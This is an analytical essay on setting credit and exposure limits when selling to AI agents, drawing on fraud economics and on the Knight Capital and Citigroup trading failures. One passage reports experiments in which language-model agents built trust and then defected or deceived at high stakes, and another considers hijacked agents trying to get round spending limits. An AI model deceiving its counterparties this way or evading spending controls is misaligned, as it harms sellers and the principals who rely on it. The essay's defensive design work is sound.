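Suppose each identity is a company that costs $200 to register, and the distributor gives each new company $15,000 of credit without a deposit. A fraudster can make up to $14,800 per company. With 100 companies, the fraudster can make up to $1.48 million and the distributor can lose up to $1.5 million. That loss would exceed the distributor's $1 million loss budget but stay within its $2 million limit on all agents combined.

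To meet the condition, the distributor could cut the limit to $200, but that is too low for selling ovens. It could also demand a deposit of $14,800, but then the buyer might as well pay in advance. A seller that cannot tell whether two cheap identities belong to the same person therefore cannot safely give either of them much unsecured credit.

The condition is easier to meet if stolen goods are hard to sell. If the fraudster can get only 40% of the ovens' value, *g* is $6,000 and a deposit of $5,800 removes his profit. The distributor would still lose up to $9,200 on each default, because its loss depends on what the ovens are worth to it. Screening also reduces the deposit needed. If the distributor detects two-thirds of the false companies before shipping anything, the average gain per company falls to $2,000 and a deposit of $1,800 is enough. This assumes the fraudster doesn't use his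 failures to learn which companies get through.

Agents also change which costs count. A long application form used to discourage people from opening a hundred accounts, but an agent can fill in a hundred forms overnight. A fee or a deposit keeps its effect because the agent's principal has to pay it each time. A prepaid first order is a weak substitute, since the buyer receives goods in return. (Buyers can also pay faithfully for a while to earn a higher limit, and default only then.)

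A deposit of this size would not stop a principal who cares more about harming the distributor than about making money, or prevent an agent from defaulting by mistake.

### Tying agents to a verified principal

The most direct remedy is to make each agent prove whom it works for. Banks must already identify their customers under "know your customer" rules. In *Know your agent*, Gordon (2026) quotes an executive at the Chinese payments group Ant who wants a similar check of who an agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorized it. Knowing whom an agent belongs to is the most useful for an exposure limit, because the seller can then apply one limit to all of a principal's agents. In the formula, verification raises *c*. An honest firm proves its identity once, while a fraudster needs another real person or company for every extra name. With a limit of $15,000 per verified person, the total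 credit available to Moltbook's users would fall from $22.5 billion to $255 million.

Such checks are at an early stage. In September 2026, Ant's international payments arm began working with Mastercard and Visa on a framework that would let card networks, wallets and marketplaces recognize one another's trusted agents. They are working through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. A month earlier, Reid and colleagues had listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that controls for agents depend on.

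Verification can reduce privacy, since whoever checks the credentials may be able to record every purchase a principal's agents make. The issuer can limit this by giving each seller a different code for the same principal. A seller could then see that forty agents share a code and add up their debts without learning who the principal is. But two sellers could not compare records to discover that they were lending to the same principal, because their codes would differ.

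Verification by payment companies could harm competition. If a few of them decide which agents count as trusted, a small developer may need approval from firms that offer rival products. Verification will also miss undeclared agents, which can still use ordinary websites. And one person can register fifty real companies, so the check has to reach the people who control them. Even then, some people will lend or sell their names.

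Even a perfect identity check does not enforce a limit. Credit Suisse knew who Hwang was and that his previous firm had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. It reviewed the relationship twice and imposed no conditions.

### Adding up identities that may be linked

If the distributor can't verify principals, it can group buyers by details that are harder to invent than a name. Anyone who steals 100 ovens needs somewhere to receive them. If 100 new companies give the same warehouse as their delivery address, the distributor can count them as one buyer until they show otherwise. It can also group buyers that share a bank account or payment card. This method will sometimes group unrelated buyers, such as restaurants in one shopping center or customers of the same freight company, and it requires the distributor to keep and compare personal data. It is less useful to sellers of software or data,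 which have no physical goods to deliver.

A combined limit on what all unverified buyers can owe, like Basel's limit for unknown clients, caps the loss even if the distributor spots none of the links between them. If that limit is $100,000, the fraudster with 100 companies can take $100,000 instead of $1.5 million. He may still find that worthwhile, so the limit may not deter him.

The shared cap puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage to established buyers, because only six newcomers could use a full $15,000 at once. Buyers can also trade capacity under a shared cap. When one of Archegos's banks had reached its maximum exposure to GSX, Hwang asked another investor to move its GSX position to a different bank. The investor agreed, and Archegos used the freed capacity.

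### Would it help if creditors compared notes?

A verified buyer with a single name can still build up a large debt by spreading it across suppliers, as Archegos did across banks. If the buyer uses $15,000 of credit from each of thirty suppliers, it owes $450,000, but each supplier sees only a small, orderly account.

The suppliers could report what they are owed to a shared register, where each of them could see the buyer's total debt. Central banks have run registers like this for bank loans. For decades, German banks reported their large loans every quarter, and the central bank told each lender how much the borrower owed in total. A quarterly register would have been too slow for Archegos, whose positions grew from about $54 billion on January 1, 2021 to over $160 billion on March 22. It would be much too slow for an agent that can approach thirty suppliers in a minute.

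For agents, a supplier would have to record its claim in the register before shipping, and the register would have to process claims one at a time. If the thirty suppliers instead just looked up the total at the same time, they would all see zero and ship.

Sharing this information raises confidentiality problems. A buyer may not want its suppliers to know how much it has borrowed, and competing suppliers should not learn one another's sales. To reveal less, the register can give suppliers only the total a buyer owes, but if the buyer has just two suppliers, each can subtract what it is owed to work out what the other is owed.

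Creditors who see the same total may also withdraw together. In February 2021, staff at Credit Suisse worried that if every bank raised Archegos's margin requirements at once, the firm would have to sell its holdings and might collapse. That danger is real, but the banks would have lost far less if Archegos had collapsed in mid-2020, when it was much smaller.

The hardest problem is probably getting every supplier to report. Buyers with something to hide will prefer suppliers that don't, and those suppliers will win sales. Archegos got a bank to lower its margin requirements by pointing to a more lenient competitor, and a buyer could use the same argument to pressure a supplier not to report. A large marketplace or payment network could require its members to report, but it would see only the debts that passed through it.

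A distributor without access to such a register can ask a new buyer what it owes elsewhere and make a false answer grounds for ending the relationship, but it should not rely on the answer. It is safer to assume that the buyer has already borrowed as much as it can from everyone else. The distributor may then be one of thirty creditors with a claim on the same small bank balance, and should expect to recover very little.

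## What would justify a higher limit?

A good customer will eventually need more than $15,000 of credit. The distributor can raise that everyday limit for one buyer while keeping its $1 million backstop. The usual reason is that the buyer has always paid, but that record justifies only a modest increase. Collateral, escrow or a solvent principal can justify a much larger one.

### How much a clean record proves

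Suppose a buyer's agent has placed 300 orders and paid for every one. If each order had a 1% chance of ending in default, the chance of 300 orders without a default would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher default rate would make such a record even less likely, so the distributor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This is a case of the rule of three: after *n* dealings without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. (Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*.)

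Even at a default rate of 1% per order, a buyer that orders every week has a 41% chance of defaulting within a year. To lower the bound from 1% to 0.1%, the distributor would need 3,000 clean orders.

The rule also assumes that dealings are independent trials under the same conditions. If an agent places 300 orders in one afternoon, they all come from the same software and draw on the same bank balance, so they provide little more evidence than a single order would. A record of 300 orders for $50 is also very weak evidence about an order for $50,000, even if the buyer didn't build that record by trading with its own false identities.

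If the agent's developer replaces the underlying model every three months, a weekly buyer places only 13 orders with each version. Thirteen clean orders show only that the failure rate is below about 21%, and the count restarts with the next version. The principal may also switch to a cheaper agent or sell the account, and the distributor would still see the same name and record. Reid and colleagues warn that in open environments, where conditions keep changing, evaluations of an agent's tendencies can become outdated if they rely on historical data.

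### Last-mile betrayal

An agent's record can be misleading even if the agent doesn't change. In what Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal, an agent builds up trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. They trace the idea to *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982).

In that game, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or cheat. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns *a*, which is more than 1, and the partner gets *b*, which is negative. If both players are known to be self-interested and know which round is the last, cooperation never starts. Both will cheat in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

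Kreps and colleagues showed that a small doubt changes this. Suppose the buyer is self-interested, but the seller thinks there is a probability *q* that the buyer plays tit for tat, meaning that it cooperates for as long as the seller does. The buyer then gains by imitating that honest type, because a single act of cheating would give it away and end the cooperation. It is certain to keep up the imitation while the number of rounds left is more than

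(2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*) / *q*.

With *a* at 1.5, *b* at −0.5 and *q* at 10%, this comes to 52 rounds. In a game of 300 rounds, the self-interested buyer therefore behaves perfectly for at least the first 248. After those rounds, the seller should still put the chance that the buyer is honest at 10%, because both types would have produced the same record.

The distributor's trade has no agreed last round, but a buyer may know that it is about to close down or retire its agent. If the distributor keeps raising the limit to reward good behavior, the stakes also grow, which gives a patient cheat a reason to wait. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient seller who wants buyers' trust but would gain by betraying it. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, her behavior changes over time, so the rule of three's assumption of constant conditions does not hold.

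Language models can behave this way, at least in games. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent moved slightly away from cooperation in round nine and made the move that maximized its own profit in the final round. In *The Traitors* (2025), models playing hidden traitors won an honest player's trust early on, partly by sharing true information, and later used that trust to turn suspicion on others. The game assigned them a deceptive role but didn't script those tactics. Neither experiment shows how often a purchasing agent would do this unprompted, but a dishonest principal could tell it to.

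The distributor's own agents may make the problem worse. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which the more capable models checked less after three games with a reliable partner. When the partner then failed twice, Anthropic's Opus model increased its checking from 1.33 to 2.51 on the study's measure. That reaction is sensible, but with a large order it would come after the loss. The distributor should set a fixed rule for which orders get checked, so that an agent cannot relax the checks after a few good weeks.

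### When does cheating pay?

A self-interested buyer can be expected to pay as long as paying is the better deal. Let *D* be what it owes when the invoice falls due, *V* the value to it of future dealings with the distributor, and *K* the collateral it has deposited. It already has the goods. If it pays, it gives up *D*, keeps the relationship and gets its collateral back. If it doesn't, it keeps *D* and loses both *V* and *K*. Cheating therefore pays when

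*D* > *V* + *K*.

Suppose a buyer saves $500 a month by using this distributor instead of the next-best supplier, and expects to keep doing so for five years. Ignoring interest, its future dealings with the distributor are worth $30,000 to it. If it has also deposited $10,000 of collateral, it has a financial incentive to cheat once its credit exceeds $40,000.

The distributor can count the collateral, but it has to guess *V*, the buyer's benefit from the relationship, which may be small even if its orders are large. If the buyer could return under a new name and win back its old terms within three months, it would lose only about $1,500 of future savings, and the $40,000 threshold would drop to $11,500. *V* also falls toward zero as a buyer prepares to close, so an amount of credit that was safe earlier in the year can later give the buyer a reason to cheat.

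A better reputation can even make cheating more attractive. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that handles customers' money for a fee and can abandon its identity after stealing. A good reputation brings in more business, which gives the agent more to lose and also more to steal. In the simplest version of the model, where reputation changes slowly and the agent posts no collateral, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

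*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*).

Here *θ* is the share of the money that the agent could steal, *f* is its fee as a share of the money, and *β* is how much it values the next period's income relative to today's. The paper's examples set *θ* at 70% and *f* at 6%. If *β* is 0.9, the honest fees are worth 60% of the money handled, which is less than the agent could steal, so a better reputation increases the temptation to steal. If *β* is 0.95, the fees are worth 120% and a better reputation makes the agent safer. An outsider has no reliable way to tell whether an agent's *β* is 0.9 or 0.95.

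These incentives don't restrain an agent that orders 400 ovens by mistake, or one hijacked by an attacker who doesn't care about the buyer's future discounts. In such cases the distributor can still recover part of its loss from *K*, but *V* doesn't help it. A $10,000 deposit therefore justifies raising the limit from $15,000 to $25,000, because the distributor still loses at most $15,000 whatever the cause. Raising it further to $40,000 relies on the buyer wanting to come back.

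### Security that does support a higher limit

The distributor has several ways to get protection that doesn't depend on the agent's good conduct.

| Security | What happens if the buyer fails to pay | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | The distributor ships nothing | A buyer who paid by card may dispute the charge |
| Escrow | A third party already holds the money and releases it on delivery | The two sides may disagree about whether the goods arrived as ordered |
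| Collateral | The distributor keeps the deposit | The debt may exceed the deposit |
| Solvent, liable principal | The distributor collects from the firm behind the agent | The firm may deny that it authorized the order, or go bankrupt first |
| Insurer | The insurer pays up to the policy's limit | The policy may exclude AI, or many claims may arrive at once |

Prepayment and escrow are the strongest justifications for a higher limit because they remove the unpaid debt. They don't restrict the agent's access to data and systems, which needs its own limit.

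A liable principal is the most practical basis for a large credit line, since established firms rarely want to lock up cash. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, stresses that the legal principal remains a person or an institution even when software initiates the payment. In traditional finance, an agent must go through account opening, identity and money-laundering checks, and an allocation of liability before it can act as a counterparty. The distributor could do a smaller version of this by checking the firm's accounts and having it sign a contract that makes it responsible for every order its agent places, including mistaken ones. Without that contract, the distributor may have no way to recover its losses except by suing, even if the principal is rich.

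For the largest orders, the distributor can also ask a named person at the buyer to confirm. Reid and colleagues recommend that the principal explicitly approve high-value or irreversible commitments before an agent makes them, with a cancellation period afterward. Confirmation would catch many errors and hijackings if it comes through a channel the agent doesn't control. Reid and colleagues also suggest cryptographic proofs that a buyer has enough funds, which can work without revealing its balance. Such a proof is more useful for an immediate payment than for 30-day credit, because the money may be gone by the due date.

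### How the Agentic Risk Standard works

The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, combines escrow, collateral and insurance to protect a customer who hires an agent. The distributor could therefore use it when paying an outside agent to exchange currency. In the paper's example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars.

1. The customer and the agent sign an agreement that sets the task, a $2 fee, the deadline and the test for success. Every later step refers to a code computed from this agreement, so neither side can substitute other terms.
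2. The customer puts the $2 fee into escrow.
3. The agent asks for the $10. An underwriter, which takes on the risk of failure for a price, can refuse to cover the job or offer terms. Here it asks the customer for a premium of 20 cents and the agent for $1 of collateral.
4. The customer pays the premium, and the agent locks its $1 in a separate vault. If either declines, a human on the customer's side must cancel the job or accept the whole risk.
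5. The system releases the $10. If the customer uses an assistant agent, that assistant must approve the release, and so must either the human or the underwriter.
6. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
7. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement. After a success, the agent gets its fee and its collateral back. After a failure, the customer gets the fee back and can claim the lost money from the underwriter, up to the policy's limit. The agent may forfeit its collateral.

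*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing agents' transactions, lists the possible outcomes of such a job as a released fee, a refunded payment, forfeited collateral or a paid claim. All of them depend on the evaluator. In this example it can easily judge the job from a bank receipt, but disputed consulting work would be much harder to assess.

Hua and colleagues tested the underwriting part in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, each with the customer's money at risk. On average, 15% of the jobs failed. When the underwriter charged premiums equal to its expected losses, customers bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended with a deficit of 1,412. With a 10% markup, it ended with a surplus of 3,419. At double the original premium, customers covered only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. An underwriter that failed to recognize any risky job charged so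 little that customers bought cover for 82% of jobs, and it lost 67,483. A guarantee can therefore be popular because it is underpriced, so a seller that relies on an underwriter should check that it has the capital to pay.

The simulation shows how the parts interact but cannot predict real savings, because the researchers made up the failure rates and the behavior of customers and agents. Their measure of customers' losses also leaves out the premiums. They regard estimating the risk as the main obstacle, since an underwriter needs the failure rates that the distributor lacks. Lichtenberg reported in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026) that Chandler Fang, a co-author whose company T54 distributes the standard's open-source code, called the paper a "first step".

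### Tying spending limits to test results

Collateral covers losses after a failure. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes to make failure less likely by letting agents spend more only if they pass certain tests. The tests measure whether an agent obeys constraints when its instructions are compressed, rejects invented facts, and revises its position under pressure in an ethical dilemma. Each score qualifies the agent for a spending tier, and the lowest of the three tiers sets its budget.

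To deal with updates, the scheme voids the certificate after any change to the model's weights or architecture. Scores also decay with age, by a factor of *e*^(−*λt*) after time *t*. If *λ* were 0.002 per day, an agent that scored 0.90 would fall below a threshold of 0.80 after about two months and need retesting. Random re-audits, more frequent at higher tiers, are meant to catch agents that get worse between tests.

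Baxi acknowledges several limitations. The scheme covers only tasks whose results a machine can verify, which excludes most consulting and creative work. Its proofs rest on idealized assumptions that no simulation or pilot has yet tested. The thresholds still need calibrating, the full set of tests is expensive, and he leaves the details of enforcement to later work.

The proof that an agent's exposure is bounded is also weaker than it seems. Baxi defines exposure as the total penalties in the agent's contracts and caps those penalties by tier, so the result follows almost directly from the definition. If an agent with a $1,000 penalty does $50,000 of damage, somebody else bears the other $49,000. Baxi argues that ability does not predict robustness, but part of his evidence comes from a test of only nine models, which is too few to rule out a relationship.

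Even so, a certificate from an auditor with access to the model could be useful to the distributor as evidence about errors and manipulation, which the buyer's incentives don't prevent. It wouldn't show whether the principal intends to pay, because a fraudster can use a very robust agent. The distributor could reasonably ask for both a certificate and collateral before extending a large credit line.

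### What low limits cost

A low limit also loses profit from honest customers. Suppose an honest newcomer would buy $15,000 of goods a month on credit, and the distributor earns 10% on those sales, or $18,000 a year. If one newcomer in ten is a fraud that takes a single $15,000 shipment, accepting all ten earns $162,000 from the honest nine and loses $15,000 to the other, so refusing them all would forgo a net $147,000 over the year. The distributor still needs the combined limit on unverified buyers, because generous terms would attract more frauds.

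Collateral shifts the cost of safety to the buyer. A $10,000 deposit costs a firm that borrows at 8% about $800 a year, which is tolerable if the relationship saves it $6,000. A new restaurant that has spent its savings on a lease may not be able to raise the deposit. A rule that grants higher limits for track records and capital therefore favors established firms, including some that are less reliable than the newcomers it keeps out. Test-based limits could have a similar effect. Baxi warns that economically powerful agents might influence whoever sets the thresholds to protect their position.

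Gatta and colleagues found that larger deposits generally shrink the range of reputations at which cheating is profitable, but also make honest work less profitable. They suggest that a larger deposit might encourage cheating if tying up the money cost more than the fee for honest work. One remedy they mention is to pay a return on the deposit. The distributor could hold deposits in an account that earns interest for the buyer, or offer newcomers smaller shipments and shorter payment terms.

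After a year without payment problems, the distributor might raise a buyer's unsecured limit from $15,000 to $20,000, since that record at least rules out incompetent agents and impatient frauds. Larger increases should require collateral, or an insurer or principal that has accepted liability.

### When to refuse

An organization that refuses credit to an agent can usually still do business with it, since even a buyer that won't say whom it represents can pay in advance. Several large financial firms have gone further and barred outside agents from moving money.

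Refusal is better when prepayment can't remove the danger, either because the agent insists on access that puts no limit on the possible loss or because the buyer probably wants to do damage. It may also be better when a deal is too small to justify the cost of checking. If an order earns $200 and legal work on the buyer's contract costs $500, the seller should refuse a buyer that wants credit and won't pay in advance.

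## What makes a limit hold at machine speed?

The distributor's credit rule, *E* + *q* ≤ *L*, caps its loss only if its software applies the rule before accepting each order. Many organizations instead check totals afterwards, in a nightly report or on a screen that somebody watches.

Let *v* be the most that an agent can get the distributor to ship per minute, and *t* the number of minutes from the first bad order until the distributor has noticed the problem and stopped it. Let *F* be the value already in flight, such as orders in a warehouse queue that will ship anyway. Then

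loss ≤ *vt* + *F*.

An agent that places 50 orders a minute at $500 each buys $25,000 of goods a minute. It reaches a $1 million limit in 40 minutes and a $15,000 limit in 36 seconds. If an employee checks the totals once an hour and needs ten minutes to close an account, the agent can take $1.75 million of goods, plus any orders still in flight. The size of the limit doesn't affect this loss, which depends on how fast the agent spends and how long it takes to stop it. A limit that someone checks afterwards may shorten that time by making the problem easier to spot, but it doesn't cap the loss.

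Financial markets are much faster. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If its owner takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Two years later, something similar happened to Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

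In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting arrived on August 1, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg.

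Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and didn't retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. Unwinding these positions cost it over $460 million.

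Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

Knight's unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. It took on an average of about $148 million of positions a minute, fast enough to exceed the limit in less than a second. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The tool also lagged when trading was heavy.

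Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight left the system running while its technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

Knight could have imposed a hard cap without new technology. It already had a control that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit, but it had no such control on the software that sent the orders.

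### The rule that Knight broke

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. The agency was mainly concerned about brokers that let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Some of these brokers did no checks of their own and relied on customers' assurances that their own controls were suitable. Even a broker that received warnings could respond too slowly. In 2009, Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a firm trading through it went far over its credit limit. The exchange sent alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the close.

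The Market Access Rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker to have controls designed to reject any order that would take a customer over a preset credit limit, or the broker over a limit on its own trading. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an abnormal price or size. The financial limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

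An order counts toward the limit when the broker sends it, even if nobody has yet traded against it. The SEC wanted this because exposure can build up faster than reports of completed trades arrive. For the distributor, this means counting each order upon acceptance, before anything leaves the warehouse.

The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says brokers may not send an excessive order and immediately cancel it, because the order might trade before the cancellation arrives. It also says that only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. A payment mandate would not meet that requirement as a limit for the distributor, because the buyer can raise it.

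The rule was already in force when Knight's servers failed, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. In their initial assessment, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The distributor can run a more useful test by sending its own system an order over the limit and checking whether it is rejected.

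### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

Citigroup had hard limits, but not on the right total. On May 2, 2022, a trader in London who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. At about $7,684 a unit, the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. That looked right for a sale of $58 million, and the trader went ahead. In notices published in 2024, two British regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, traced the order through Citigroup's controls.

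| Control | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion and 200 million shares per stock | Block | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| $100 million for the whole basket | Warning | The trader overrode it |
| $50 million, or 30% of average daily trading, per stock | Warning | The trader overrode it |
| Final confirmation, showing $196 billion | Warning | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Entry checks in the trading system | Block | Stopped 7 orders worth $7 billion because of missing data and closed markets |
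| Four controls on orders being traded | Automatic suspension | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| 284 alerts to monitoring staff | Warning | Staff did not pass them on |

The trader noticed the mistake on a risk report and, after several attempts, canceled the rest of the order about 14 minutes after selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A major European share index was down just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of about £62 million.

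The most important missing control was a hard limit on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. By 2022 it was set at $4 billion, which would have stopped the entire order. London's hard limits applied to each stock separately, so 291 orders passed even though they added up to $196 billion. A buyer who splits a large purchase into small orders exploits the same weakness.

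London's $100 million warning for the whole basket did go off, but it was in a pop-up with 711 messages, and only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The message also said the software could not calculate the basket's value because of the missing price data. A safer system would have refused the order until it could calculate the value. The distributor's software should likewise reject an order if it cannot find the price or look up what the buyer already owes.

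### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

Nobody at Knight or Citigroup was trying to defeat the limits, but a hijacked agent might. The code that enforces a limit should therefore run where no agent can change or bypass it.

This applies to the distributor's own sales agent as well as to its customers' agents. A buyer's agent might persuade the sales agent to offer $200,000 of credit. The offer won't lead to a shipment if only a separate program can release goods from the warehouse and that program applies the limit in ordinary code. The sales agent also must not have the authority to sign binding contracts on its own, or the buyer could demand the goods or sue.

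*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents that spend their owners' money. A separate program controls the key that signs payments and runs eight fixed checks, including a maximum per payment, an overall budget and a list of permitted recipients. The program reads the amount and the recipient from the payment itself, because a hijacked agent could describe a $9,000 payment as $90. It keeps the running totals in storage that the agent cannot write to, and accepts a new spending policy only if the owner has signed it.

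All of this depends on the agent having no other route to the key. Wang states that the guarantee is void if the agent can call the signing functions directly. It is also void for a sales agent that has a spare login to the warehouse system.

### Reserving the money first

Suppose a buyer has $10,000 of credit left, and its agents send 100 orders of $10,000 at the same moment. If the distributor's software processes the orders in parallel, it may check each one against the full $10,000 before any of the others has reduced the balance. In that case, the distributor approves all 100 orders, worth $1 million in total.

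The solution is to reserve the amount before acting on the order. Let *U* be what the buyer owes for completed orders and *R* the total reserved for orders still in progress. The software accepts an order only if

*U* + *R* + *q* ≤ *L*,

and it adds *q* to *R* in the same indivisible step, so that no other order can read the balance in between. The first of the 100 orders then reserves the last $10,000, and the software refuses the other 99. When the goods ship, the amount moves from *R* to *U*. If the order falls through, the software releases the reservation.

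Software that enforces a limit should release the money reserved for an order only once it knows that the order can no longer ship. If it releases a reserved $10,000 after a minute because the warehouse is slow to answer, the buyer can spend the same $10,000 again while the first shipment is being loaded.

Agents also tend to resend an order when they get no reply. The distributor can give every order a unique number and ignore repeats, so that a lost message doesn't cause two shipments. Citigroup had an automatic check for duplicates, but a software bug switched it off when staff disabled another control. In May 2021, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, its system began sending about 600 orders a second for the same stock. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup had stopped the orders by 14:45, after sending more than a million. If the rate was steady, it sent over half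 of them after the exchange noticed.

A hostile buyer could abuse reservations by reserving credit for orders it never completes, which would leave less for honest buyers under a shared limit. Seven fake companies reserving $15,000 each could fill a $100,000 limit on unverified buyers without receiving any ovens. The distributor can reduce this risk by canceling orders that the buyer doesn't confirm within a few minutes and by making repeat offenders pay in advance.

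Checking one central balance for every order may be slow for a firm that takes orders through several systems. SEC staff note that a broker may split a customer's limit among exchanges, as long as the parts add up to no more than the whole. The distributor could similarly allow a buyer $10,000 on its website and $5,000 through a marketplace. The buyer's total can't exceed $15,000, but the marketplace might refuse an order while the buyer still has credit on the website.

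### When authority changes during a negotiation

An agent that checks its authority only once may also rely on an outdated limit. Reid and colleagues imagine a server-buying agent whose limit falls from $20,000 to $10,000 during negotiations. If that agent then agreed to pay $18,000, the seller would have an order $8,000 over the buyer's current limit, and probably a dispute.

The buyer's software should read the limit again when the agent commits, and reserve the money in the same step. If it checks even one second earlier, the limit could change before the agent commits. The seller cannot see the buyer's internal systems, but it can ask them to confirm the agent's authority just before it accepts a large order. A signed mandate is weaker evidence because, if it is valid for an hour, the seller may rely on an old limit until it expires unless the seller also checks whether the buyer has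 withdrawn it.

The credit a seller has available for a buyer can also change during a negotiation. A buyer with $15,000 of credit might have two agents negotiating separate orders of $12,000 each. Either order is acceptable when the talks begin, but the seller can't accept both. The seller should make its offers subject to the credit available at acceptance, so that it doesn't have to reserve credit for talks that may last for weeks.

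### Delays before irreversible steps

Citigroup's loss would probably have been far larger if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. Spreading the sales was meant to get a good average price, but it also gave the trader time to cancel. By then, Citigroup had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders that reached the algorithm.

An organization can build in such a delay on purpose. If the distributor holds every order for *d* minutes and can cancel it during that time, only orders placed more than *d* minutes before the stop will have shipped. The bound becomes

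loss ≤ *v*(*t* − *d*) + *F*,

or just *F* if the delay is longer than *t*. In the earlier example, where the distributor took 70 minutes to notice and stop the agent, a one-hour hold cuts the maximum from $1.75 million to $250,000, plus anything in flight. With a two-hour hold, nothing from the faulty run has to ship.

A delay is useful only if something detects the problem before the delay ends. One of Citigroup's monitoring teams sent an email about the faulty basket at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader canceled it. The distributor must also have the right to cancel. In 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. The exchange's rules did not allow Mizuho to cancel the resulting trade.

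Delays can lose sales, since a restaurant whose oven has just broken may buy from whoever can deliver that day. The distributor could ship ordinary orders at once and hold those that are unusually large or going to a new address. It could also hold a request for thousands of records before releasing any of them.

A cancellation window after the deal also protects a buyer whose agent made a mistake, but a calculating buyer could exploit it, for example by ordering ten ovens, continuing to look for a better price and cancelling at the last minute for free. A small cancellation fee would discourage this while still letting a buyer whose agent made a mistake avoid most of the cost.

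### Blocked customers and ignored warnings

A hard limit will sometimes stop a good order. If the distributor earns 10% on its sales, it loses $500, and perhaps the customer, each time it wrongly refuses a $5,000 order. A soft limit avoids this by letting an employee review the order and approve it, but in practice, people who see many false alarms stop checking the orders.

Citigroup had evidence of this before the $444 billion basket. In November 2020 a trader closed a pop-up warning about prices and sent the orders anyway. Data problems often triggered that pop-up, but this time the fault was real and caused a minor loss. Audits that year found that managers didn't monitor how often traders overrode soft limits. Credit Suisse, too, had ample warning that Archegos was over its limits.

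Simple arithmetic shows why reviewers get careless. Wang's targets for *AESP*, which he has not yet tested, are to block at least 90% of unauthorized payments while stopping or referring to a human no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Suppose a seller's order checks performed exactly that well, and one order in 1,000 was bad. Out of 10,000 orders, the checks would catch 9 of the 10 bad ones and flag about 500 good ones. A reviewer would find a real problem in fewer than one in fifty flagged orders. At 50 orders a minute, the reviewer would have about 150 flagged orders to check every hour, or one every 24 seconds.

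For dealings with untrusted agents, the limits that protect the distributor from serious harm should therefore be hard, including the $1 million backstop, the combined limit on all agents and the everyday $15,000 limit for strangers. Warnings are more useful before a limit is reached. The SEC suggested early-warning thresholds for brokers and their customers, and the distributor could similarly warn a buyer at $12,000, so that the buyer can pay an invoice before its next order is refused.

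A hard limit has to be low enough to block serious errors. After the 2022 error, Citigroup cut its hard limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The distributor can keep its everyday limit low if a person can raise it for a particular buyer. SEC staff allow a broker to raise a limit that has just blocked an order if the circumstances justify it and the broker records its reasons. At the distributor, the person who makes that decision should not earn a commission on the sale.

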